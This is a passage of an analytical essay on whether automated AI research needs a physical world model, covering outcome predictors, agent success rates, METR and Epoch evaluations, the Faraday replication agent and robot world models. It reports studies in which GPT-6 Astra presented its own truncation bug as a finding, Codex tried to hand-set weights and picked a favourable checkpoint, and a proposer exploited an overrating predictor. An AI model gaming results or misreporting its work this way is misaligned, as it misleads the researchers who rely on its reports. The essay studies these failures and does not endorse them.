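The most worrying result came from a version of the experiment that never added new records. GPT-6 Sol ordered pairs of the Qwen model's proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training, but only 37% by the end, which is worse than chance. When the experiment regularly added new records, it was still right 61% of the time.

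The proposals had changed while the predictor stayed the same. Rewarding a model for high predictions encourages good ideas, but equally encourages bad ideas that the predictor overrates. One such bad idea was to change how much text Nanochat processed before each update of its weights. GPT-6 Sol had no record of this change and predicted that it would help, but it did serious harm. The Qwen model kept proposing the change until it made up 79% of the model's Nanochat proposals. In the version with new records, the researchers ran seven proposals that used the change, and five of them made Nanochat worse. The change's share of proposals then fell to 8%.

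New records can also mislead a model. In another version, Lin and colleagues ran randomly chosen proposals instead of those with the highest predictions. One proposal replaced part of an OLMo model's attention mechanism, which lets the model draw on earlier text, and happened to work well on one task. This single unrepresentative success led GPT-6 Sol to favour the change, which eventually appeared in 53% of the proposals for the OLMo test tasks, where it made performance worse by 0.0164 on average.

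### Why ten examples didn't help in *ArchitectureIQ*

Ren and colleagues found that ten solved examples hardly changed their models' scores, which seems to conflict with the large benefit of records. The human researchers didn't clearly improve as they worked through the questions either. But the examples differed from the records in several ways.

The most important difference is probably that every question in *ArchitectureIQ* has its own dataset. Knowing which recipe did best on two interleaved spirals helps little in predicting which will do best on sequences of random symbols. Wang and colleagues' records from the same environment share a starting model, data and budget, so each result is evidence about the setup in the next question. Their results fit this explanation, since records from other environments helped less than records from the same one.

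Ten is also a small number. The statistical formula that came close to the best models' scores was trained on hundreds of questions, so the questions do have patterns that a learner can pick up from enough examples. The number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because 34 records were enough to help in the coding environment. Each of those records gave the size of a gain, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice question only identifies the winner and doesn't show whether an optimizer won by a little or a lot.

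Finally, the examples may have repeated information the models already had. Many *ArchitectureIQ* questions depend on general rules about optimizers, which Opus 5 could already write down without examples. But information about how a particular OLMo3 setup responds to changes was available to it only from the records. Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations. Doing so would require giving a model hundreds of *ArchitectureIQ* results from a single dataset.

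### Small models and familiar changes

All the tests of pretraining across environments used small models. A company would most like to use records from small models to predict what a change will do to a model hundreds or thousands of times larger. Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

The interventions were also mostly of familiar kinds, such as new learning rate schedules, optimizers and attention settings. Lin and colleagues drew their initial experiments from a library of known techniques. Removing close copies from the records makes a test harder, but the remaining questions still mostly concern familiar techniques. For something as unusual as the transformer was in 2017, there might be no similar experiment to learn from.

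A predicted gain is also a single number, whereas Ziming Liu wants a model that predicts the whole training curve. Ko and colleagues' model comes closer because it predicts the progress reports a program prints, but it does this for short competition programs.

None of these studies repeated the test in which the models did worst, the one where only the data changed. In the Muon example, the fact that mattered was written in the recipe. Opus 5 can evidently use a fact like that, but it may still miss one it has to work out from the training data.

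### LeCun's claim about consequences

Opus 5 can partly predict how an action such as changing an optimizer will affect the loss. LeCun's claim that language models are completely incapable of predicting the consequences of their actions is therefore false for this kind of action. Before it had seen any records, Opus 5 had an average rank correlation of 0.51 in one set of environments and 0.63 in the other, while a model with no ability to predict these effects would score about zero. The claim fits some of the weaker models better, since at least one of them ranked the interventions worse than chance until it had records to learn from.

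LeCun could reply that the model made these predictions only because researchers asked for them, and that a separate program then compared the answers and chose what to run, so by his standard the combination is no longer a pure language model. This is a reasonable point about planning, but it doesn't defend the claim about prediction. Having to ask for predictions also isn't much of an obstacle to automating research, since an agent can ask itself for a forecast before each run, as ForeAgent does.

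An agent looking for improvements moves towards ideas unlike those on record, and Lin and colleagues found that predictions can then become worse than guessing. LeCun would have a stronger case if he argued from this, since these are the predictions the agent most needs. But any learned predictor can fail in this way, including the kind he wants to build, and about a hundred additional experiments prevented most of the damage.

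This changes the objection to premise 5, which says that language models have every other predictive ability that AI research needs. If Opus 5 predicts well after reading a few hundred results, it mainly lacked experience of the particular project. A company can supply that experience for small models, where each experiment costs a few hundred dollars, but not for its largest training runs, which it can afford to do only a few times.

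## What automated AI researchers do well and where they fail

Companies now give agents real research tasks, which provides a fairly direct test of step 4 of the digital argument, the claim that lacking a physical model is no obstacle to automating AI research. If step 4 is true, agents should complete much of this work, and their failures should have causes other than ignorance of the physical world. These causes are harder to establish than success rates because records of failed tasks seldom include the reason for the failure.

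### Tasks that researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how well coding agents handle work given to them by the company's own researchers. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

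Monitoring a run requires some idea of what a healthy run looks like, so the 79% suggests that agents have at least a modest research world model. Their 25% success rate on serving code is more surprising, since serving code fits the description in step 2 and a program can measure how quickly the model answers. Serving code may be hard because it has to fit into a large system that other people keep changing, or because it depends on details of the chips, but we can't tell which from the percentages.

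Agents also need more help with longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports from OpenAI's September data that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. Agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed broken infrastructure and watched runs, and did little high-level planning. The Rundown AI reports that the September success charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the true success rates were lower.

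This work is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the highest spending at $23,000 a day. The median daily spending would pay for about twelve of the small training experiments that Wang and colleagues collected, so a company that buys this much agent time could spend the money on more experiments instead.

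### Tasks with a clock and tasks with a judge

METR measures agents on tasks that skilled people have also done. Its main figure, the *time horizon*, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that it doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year:

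2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. But models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and on optimization, where the aim is to improve a score. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 25% for serving code, unless the gap arises because METR's tasks, unlike OpenAI's codebase, are self-contained.

METR also tried tasks that only a person could grade. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

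Designing an evaluation is similar to doing research. An evaluation is uninformative if every model passes or every model fails, so the designer has to guess how models will behave before testing them, and also has to know what colleagues want to find out. The AI-designed evaluations could have failed on either count.

### Work for a demanding employer

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested whether models could do the jobs of Epoch AI's staff. They gave the models tasks that employees do regularly, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Someone still has to find and fix what the models got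 wrong, so they are less useful than the score suggests.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. In planning tasks, models suggested promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

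*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

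Relying on a first attempt is an odd weakness for a system that works in code, where trying again often takes little effort. An agent that can't recognise better work will also gain less from producing ten drafts and choosing one.

### A small model in charge of a large one

The same model usually handles both programming and scientific judgment, so it is hard to tell which skill is lacking. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) uses separate models for the two. Its agent, Faraday, is a language model with 27 billion weights that uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a tool. Codex ran on GPT-5.5, which may have about five trillion weights. Faraday chooses what to investigate, gives Codex coding instructions and evaluates what it returns.

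The 310 tasks come from 100 well-known papers. In each task, the agent receives a paper with one results figure blanked out and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to reproduce the result. If the original experiment was too big for that, the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim. It also has to fill in any details the paper omits.

No program can grade this exactly, so a separate copy of Codex acted as judge. It could see the original figure and rerun the agent's code, and it rated each attempt from 0 to 1 on five things:

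- how closely the new figure matched the original
- how well it supported the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tested what the paper described
- whether the agent used its computing time well
- whether it had behaved honestly

The reward for reinforcement learning was the average of the five. Faraday practised on 242 tasks from machine learning papers, making eight attempts each time it worked on a task.

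Before this training, the small model, with the same access to Codex, was the weakest system in the comparison. Afterwards, it beat both Codex alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of the 68 tasks it hadn't practised, which came from papers that apply AI to other sciences. Its average score on them was 8% higher than Codex's and 6% higher than Claude's. It won 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

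Codex was available to do the programming either way, so most of Faraday's gain over Codex alone must come from how Faraday directed it. One of the papers showed that a certain kind of network could learn precise timing. When the first training run failed, Codex tried to set the network's weights by hand, which would have produced the right figure without any learning. Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. Working without Faraday, Codex nudged the network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a saved version that happened to show it. In another task, Faraday ran training five times at each dataset size to see how much the results varied, while Codex's best attempt ran each size once.

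Better instructions didn't close the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's prompt over 24 rounds using the judge's comments. The final prompt listed the specific mistakes Codex kept making, but Codex hardly improved. Faraday seems to have learned something more like a habit than a piece of information that could be added to a prompt.

Faraday's wins may partly reflect a tendency to produce work that suits the judge, which ran on the same model as Faraday's tool. Falck and colleagues compared the judge's rankings with those of people who had or were studying for PhDs, using tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed. Two people ranked about 65% of pairs of attempts in the same order, and the judge agreed with a person on about 60%, so even experts only loosely agree on what a good replication is. In a second study, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases,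 compared with about 14 expected by chance. Because the researchers had picked cases where the judge strongly favoured Faraday, this confirms that some of its wins were real but doesn't show that people would prefer its work on average.

Even with that doubt, the experiment is good evidence that a model can program very well and still lack judgment that a much smaller model can learn. Some of that judgment is prediction, because shrinking an experiment sensibly requires guessing whether its effect will still appear at the smaller size. So premise 5 was probably false of GPT-5.5, which newer models have since replaced. But Faraday learned the missing judgment using papers and a share of a GPU, which fits the weak conclusion of the digital argument very well.

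### What causes the failures

The table sorts the failures by their most likely cause. The researchers reported some of these causes, and the others are inferences from what the agents did.

| Failure | Most likely cause | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a flaw in its own setup as a finding | Weak checking | Stated by Hong and colleagues |
| Preferring its own output to better human work | Weak checking | Inferred |
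| Running each training setup only once | Weak checking | Inferred |
| Reusing existing ideas | Poor choice of question | Inferred |
| Designing evaluations that nobody found useful | Poor choice of question, or poor prediction | Inferred |
| Suggesting directions but not workable experiments | Poor prediction of results | Inferred |
| Doing worse at replicating recent papers | Poor prediction of what a smaller experiment will show, or less to read about the paper | Suggested by Falck and colleagues |
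| Doing worse on papers from other sciences | Missing scientific knowledge, perhaps some of it physical | Suggested by Falck and colleagues |
| Failing at serving code | Unknown | |

Only the results on papers from other sciences suggest that agents may need a model of the physical world. Falck and colleagues think agents may find these papers harder because they require expertise from several fields, which could include knowledge of how molecules and materials behave. But Faraday got better at these papers by practising only on machine learning, so a lack of physical knowledge doesn't explain all of the difficulty.

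Poor prediction and weak checking are hard to separate. A researcher who expected the models in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment to need more room would have set a higher limit. One who didn't expect this could still have opened a few of the empty answers and seen what went wrong. Either skill would have prevented the mistake, but checking is probably easier to supply, since a person can write "look at the empty answers first" into an agent's instructions. Faraday's rival shows that such instructions don't always work. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, a server scored every attempt, so the agents depended less on their own checking.

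An automated researcher may predict results well and still choose poor questions. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the effects of changes to machine learning programs fairly well, and the effects of familiar ideas are the easiest to forecast. An agent that prefers ideas it is confident about could therefore propose nothing new.

A broader explanation is that companies train models on work that a program can grade, the kind that Wei expects AI to master. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. Falck and colleagues likewise blame training on closed-ended problems for some of the trouble agents have with replication. Their results support this, because rewarding a model for judged work made it better at such work. If this is the main cause,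 agents lack practice at the open-ended parts of research, and more time with physical objects wouldn't provide it.

### Which tasks reach the agents

OpenAI's 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and people don't usually delegate work they expect to come back wrong. The rate can therefore fall even as agents improve. In an invented example, a team has 100 tasks of this length in a month and gives 40 to agents, which complete 46% of them, or about 18. If the agents improve and the team gives them 80 tasks, including harder ones, the success rate might fall to 40% while the number of completed tasks rises to 32.

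Epoch's figures, by contrast, tend to understate how ready models are, because its tests exclude work that models can already do. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

A person had already decided that each task in OpenAI's data was worth doing, so a high success rate is weak evidence that agents can choose research questions themselves. A company could test this by randomly assigning projects to agents or human teams, letting the agents run theirs from the beginning, and comparing the results.

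### How much faster research has become

Measuring the progress of a whole company avoids the problem of selected tasks, because it counts the result no matter who did the work. METR tried this at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

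METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4.

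METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2).

That is much less than the growth in code. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, works out what this implies for a researcher's total output and gets more than a doubling, provided that each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple formula of the kind economists use shows why eightfold code needn't mean eightfold research:

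research output = codeᵃ × other work¹⁻ᵃ

Here *a* is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. If code and everything else matter equally (*a* = 0.5) and only code grows eightfold, research output grows by a factor of √8 ≈ 2.8. If *a* is a third, output doubles. Output grows less than code because the rest of the job, including the choice of experiments, has not improved.

A 1.7-fold speed-up from systems with no bodies strongly supports the weak conclusion. It is less informative about premise 5, because people at Anthropic still chose the experiments and caught the mistakes.

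METR saw evidence that might have been more informative, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public. It removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic's published estimates had also revealed less than its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Privately, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

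*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of Anthropic's research is delayed by a lack of computing power and how much by the wait for a person to decide what to run.

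## Research whose results must be tested in the physical world

Automated AI research can aim to improve AI at tasks that people do in code, including AI research itself, or to build AI that copes with the physical world. An agent pursuing the first goal can measure success by running a program. Progress on the second has to be measured physically, for example by whether a robot picks up a cup or drops it. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about how soon AI could run a robot that clears a table.

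Step 2 of the digital argument is therefore only partly true for the second goal. Researchers write the robot's training program in code, but they can't tell from the code alone whether the robot works. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) attributes much of coding agents' success to the advantages of working in code, and notes that the physical world offers none of these by default.

### The Goodhart Singularity

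Many people expect the first goal to lead quickly to the second. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives Aschenbrenner as an example, since he imagined data centres of automated researchers improving their methods until they could solve robotics too. Reed thinks that a system improving itself in isolation would get better at its benchmarks and at little else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

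1. AI systems, like people, need practice to acquire most skills.
2. For most skills, AI companies don't have the data that such practice requires.
3. Better *sample efficiency*, or learning more from each example, won't fix this, because for most tasks the data don't exist.
4. Simulation won't fix it either. Automated researchers couldn't judge success at tasks they don't yet understand, and some of the missing information depends on what people will turn out to want.
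5. So companies can get the data only by putting models to work throughout the economy.

Reed exempts coding from his argument because programmers' code is a record of the work itself, while most writing about other jobs only describes them, and because AI companies can test coding models on their own staff. He therefore does not dispute the digital argument as it applies to the first goal. His argument also extends well beyond physical work, to tasks such as managing a company and winning an election.

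### Testing the premises

Reed's evidence for premise 1 is that models' abilities are uneven. Claude writes convincing strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, presumably because it has read far more commentary than records of games. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It had language models write control programs for robots, practise with them and save useful routines for later. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's programs succeeded in simulation.

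| What the robot faced | Success |
|---|---|
| New starting positions in tasks it had practised | 87.8% |
| Practised tasks with changed scenes or faulty hardware | 59.7% |
| New tasks in the same simulator | 33.3% |
| New tasks in a different simulator | 28.7% |

The agent could explore the scenes before the new tasks, but it didn't know what the tasks would be. Practice clearly matters a lot, but some of the skill carried over to the new tasks, mostly general routines such as ways of gripping. Models with higher scores on a general index of ability also tended to write better robot programs. This counts against a strict reading of premise 1, because a model's practice at programming evidently helps it with robots.

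Premise 2 is largely true of robots. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) combined 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. They contained 6,692 hours of recorded actions, or about nine months of one robot working nonstop, while a large language model's training text would take 400,000 years to read. But companies can pay to collect more, and the robotics company Dyna has reported training on a million hours of human and robot video.

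Premise 3 depends on what counts as relevant data. If there are none, learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help. But data about one subject can be relevant to another. *Do It Like Darwin* argues that Charles Darwin could have worked out natural selection from existing knowledge of geology and animal breeding, without any new experiments. One reader pointed out that Darwin is an awkward example, because he was a geologist himself and collected much of his evidence on a five-year voyage. Another objected more generally that a language model can do nothing if the data it needs don't exist.

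One of the SEAR runs gives some support to the first half of premise 4, about judging success. Opus 5 had to practise without an outside judge, so it built its own program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the checker on sixteen attempts. In the three that failed, the object had not moved at all, so the calibration included no example of an object that moved to the wrong place. The checker then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Most of those attempts ended there, without another try at grasping the object. The run scored 4.6%, while two otherwise identical runs without that checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

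People can help agents judge physical trials without supervising every one. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a few minutes of recorded successes and failures for each task. The agents wrote programs to judge success and reset the scene, and people assessed these programs before the research began. The agents then improved the robots' behaviour on their own. So agents can learn to judge success at a physical task, but they need examples from the real robot and some human checking.

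The other half of premise 4 is about people's preferences. Reed compares it to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he spends weeks planning a strategy that the other players ruin within minutes. Similarly, nobody can simulate a market exactly, because customers haven't yet decided what they will buy. This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated system could learn to run a restaurant, but not that it could learn to grip a cup, because a cup has no preferences and anyone can measure its weight and friction.

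For physical skills, the premises therefore support a conclusion weaker than premise 5. Someone has to run trials on real robots, but the trials needn't involve the whole economy. Xiao and colleagues had eight robot stations. Reed acknowledges that an AI company could build its own factories instead of waiting for customers, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

He also considers whether an AI system could leave the data centre unprepared for the physical world and learn very quickly once there. He doubts that automated researchers could develop such a fast learner without varied real problems to test it on. Fast learning is already possible on a narrow task. Claude Fable 5.1 took 2.5 hours to learn to type random digits on a real number pad with a robot hand, at over five keys a second. But that task has an exact score and resets itself after every keystroke, which makes it unusually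 like a task in code.

### Whether the approach or the data is missing

A different doubt is that language models may automate research within their own approach without that approach ever leading to general intelligence. Much current AI research consists of recombining known techniques, building training tasks and keeping whatever improves a score. Agents could do all of this much faster than people and still produce only better language models. Reed's problem would shrink as companies collected more data from the real world, but solving this one would take a new method, perhaps the kind of physical world model that LeCun wants to build.

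But an agent that can run experiments on language models can also run them on other kinds of network. Even if it never thought of a new approach itself, it might be a powerful tool for people looking for one. The doubt is therefore more convincing about what agents will choose to work on than about what they could work on.

Kevin D'Souza, in *The Physical World is the Hidden Compute*, divides science by subject. In "computationally native" science, which includes machine learning, theorem proving and some chip design, an automated system can generate and test ideas inside a computer. In "physically grounded" science, which includes biology, medicine, climate and robotics, the hard part is getting the right data from the world. D'Souza regards an experiment as a way of having the world do a calculation for us. A chemist who mixes two liquids doesn't have to compute what every electron will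 do, but a simulation has to approximate it, which takes a great deal of computation. Hassabis made a similar distinction at Davos between coding and the natural sciences.

Research on AI for robots doesn't fit into either group, because it is both machine learning and robotics. Given this overlap, a defender of the digital argument can reasonably reply to Reed that research on physical world models is itself done largely in code, on existing recordings.

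### How V-JEPA 2 learned to move a robot arm

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a good test of that reply. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages, using LeCun's joint embedding approach. In the first stage, they hid parts of the picture in over a million hours of internet video and trained a network with up to a billion weights to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts. This stage involved no robots or actions.

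In the second stage, the researchers froze that network and trained a smaller one, with about 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The video came from a public dataset called DROID, which people recorded while steering the arm remotely. The smaller network learned to predict the description of the next scene from the description of the current scene, the arm's position and the arm's next movement. It is therefore a world model in the "state, action, next state" sense.

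To use it, a person shows the system a picture of the goal, such as the cup in its new place. The system imagines many possible movements and looks for those that minimise

distance = | predicted description after the movements − description of the goal |

The model tries 800 candidate plans, concentrates on the best, and repeats this ten times. It then makes the first movement, looks at the scene again and makes a new plan. Planning each movement takes 16 seconds. A rival model that generated video took four minutes and did worse.

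Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. It reached the target position in every trial. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and it moved the cup to a new place in 80% of trials and the box in 65%. When the task was to move an object, the system also received pictures of two intermediate stages. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well.

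V-JEPA 2 is evidence against premise 3. Sixty-two hours of robot data were enough to teach the network some useful skill because it had already learned so much from videos without robots.

An agent without a body could have done much of this research:

| Step | Does it need a robot? |
|---|---|
| Choosing and filtering the internet video | No |
| Training the video network | No |
| Recording the arm's movements | Yes, but other people had already done it |
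| Training the network that predicts the effects of actions | No |
| Comparing versions by their errors on unseen recordings | No |
| Placing the camera and running the final trials | Yes |
| Recording new kinds of movement | Yes |

### Replacing robot trials with prediction error

RoboJEPA, Meta's successor from October 2026, makes the reply stronger. Zholus and colleagues trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on top of an updated video network, V-JEPA 2.1. They measured how well each predicted the next nine steps of recordings it hadn't seen. The error followed a scaling law in which the exponent itself changes with the computing power C:

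error = floor + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

They fitted the four numbers (the floor, A, α and γ) to models with up to 2 billion weights, then used the curve to forecast the errors of the two larger models. On recordings of real robots, the forecast was off by about 0.0006, compared with an error above 0.2.

In simulated kitchens, models with lower errors tended to do better at moving the arm. An agent could therefore use the error on unseen recordings as a proxy for success on a real robot, and improve the robot's world model much as Karpathy's agent improved a language model.

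The proxy failed in one case, when the arm had to move around an obstacle. Models with 300 million weights often beat models with a billion at this task, even though larger models generally predicted better. Training had rewarded accuracy only over very short sequences, but getting around an obstacle requires a longer plan. After Zholus and colleagues added a final stage of training on ten-step predictions and sharper images, success rose with computing power as expected. They found the problem in simulation, so an agent could have found it too.

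On a real robot arm, the largest RoboJEPA model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50% and moved them to a new place in 27%. Larger models generally did better, but the researchers tested only one version of each size on the arm, so most of the evidence that prediction error can replace robot trials comes from simulation. The 27% isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's figures, because RoboJEPA received only a picture of the final goal.

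The floor in the formula is the bigger problem for an agent in a data centre. The models were already close to it, and Zholus and colleagues think that further progress will probably require more varied robot data, not just larger models. An agent can learn a lot from existing recordings, but once it has used them up, someone has to run a robot to collect more.

### The gap between simulation and reality

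A simulator provides limited new data because it contains only the effects its designers included, with values they had to estimate. A robot that succeeds in simulation may therefore fail in the real world. Roboticists call this the *sim-to-real gap*. Xiao and colleagues measured it with Push-T, a task in which a robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three of their coding agents solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot because friction and the robot's movements varied from trial to trial.

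The agents did better on other tasks when they could combine several learning methods. Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, but the robot was allowed eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on about 40% of attempts would reach the same rate. They were not independent, because the robot could learn from seeing its last attempt fail, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill in itself.

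Simulation can also work better than real data. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents for physical tasks, describes a system called PyRUA-DataFarm. Its agent watches one recording of a real robot, rebuilds the task in a simulator and generates practice examples for about 80 cents each. Robots trained on 100 of these succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for robots trained on 100 examples that people recorded by steering the robot. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the results were 87 and 46, presumably because the simulated examples were more varied. The size of the gap between simulation and reality therefore depends on the task and on how carefully someone matches the simulator to a real robot.

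Simulators can also score results incorrectly. The survey cites an audit of seven simulation benchmarks that found 22 bugs, including a scoring program that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the corrections, one method's score on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%. An agent working only in the simulator would have discarded that method.

Practising on a real robot doesn't guarantee a fair test either. In the SEAR experiments, six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten test scenes set up by a person. The agents had arranged their own practice scenes and rarely made them hard. Only 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice attempts at Push-T required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes.

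Wang and colleagues also looked at all 116 failures and partial successes in these physical tests. In 87 of them, the program had stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, often after a single bad result. Fable 5.1, for example, had set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 metres, although tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56 metres. The agent could have used the robot to check this limit but never did, so embodiment alone didn't correct the mistake.

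### What physical trials cost

An agent can easily return code to an earlier version, but after a robot moves a cup, a person or machine has to put it back. The survey reports that in one set of simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 28% of the time when it had only the robot's sensor readings. With unlimited returns to saved points, which a real robot doesn't have, it succeeded 53% of the time, often by retrying just the hard part.

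Each trial is also slow. In the SEAR experiments, an attempt by a finished program took a median of 3.8 minutes. GPT-6 Astra scored 88% instead of 41% when it watched the scene and chose each movement itself, but these live attempts took a median of 12.8 minutes.

The number of trials matters even more, because a single success or failure contains so little information. Suppose an agent wants to know whether a change has improved a robot that succeeds about half the time. If it tests the old and new versions *n* times each, the standard error of the difference is

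√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n )

With ten trials of each version, the standard error is 22 percentage points, so the agent could not detect a real improvement of five points. To make the standard error half as large as the improvement, the agent needs 800 trials of each version. At 3.8 minutes per trial, 1,600 trials take about 101 hours on one robot. Karpathy's loop could run about 1,200 experiments in that time.

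Adding robots shortens the wait, but less than proportionally. Xiao and colleagues' agents needed about five hours for Push-T with one robot and about two with eight. In their pin-insertion experiments, each robot spent more of its time idle as the group grew, because the agents were reading one another's results.

It is therefore hardly practical for an agent to build up many small improvements, as Karpathy's did, if each one has to show up in robot trials. The agent would have to find most of them through simulation or prediction error and use the robot only for occasional checks. It would also have to predict which improvements were likely to carry over to a real robot, and a better model of the physical world could save it days of trials.
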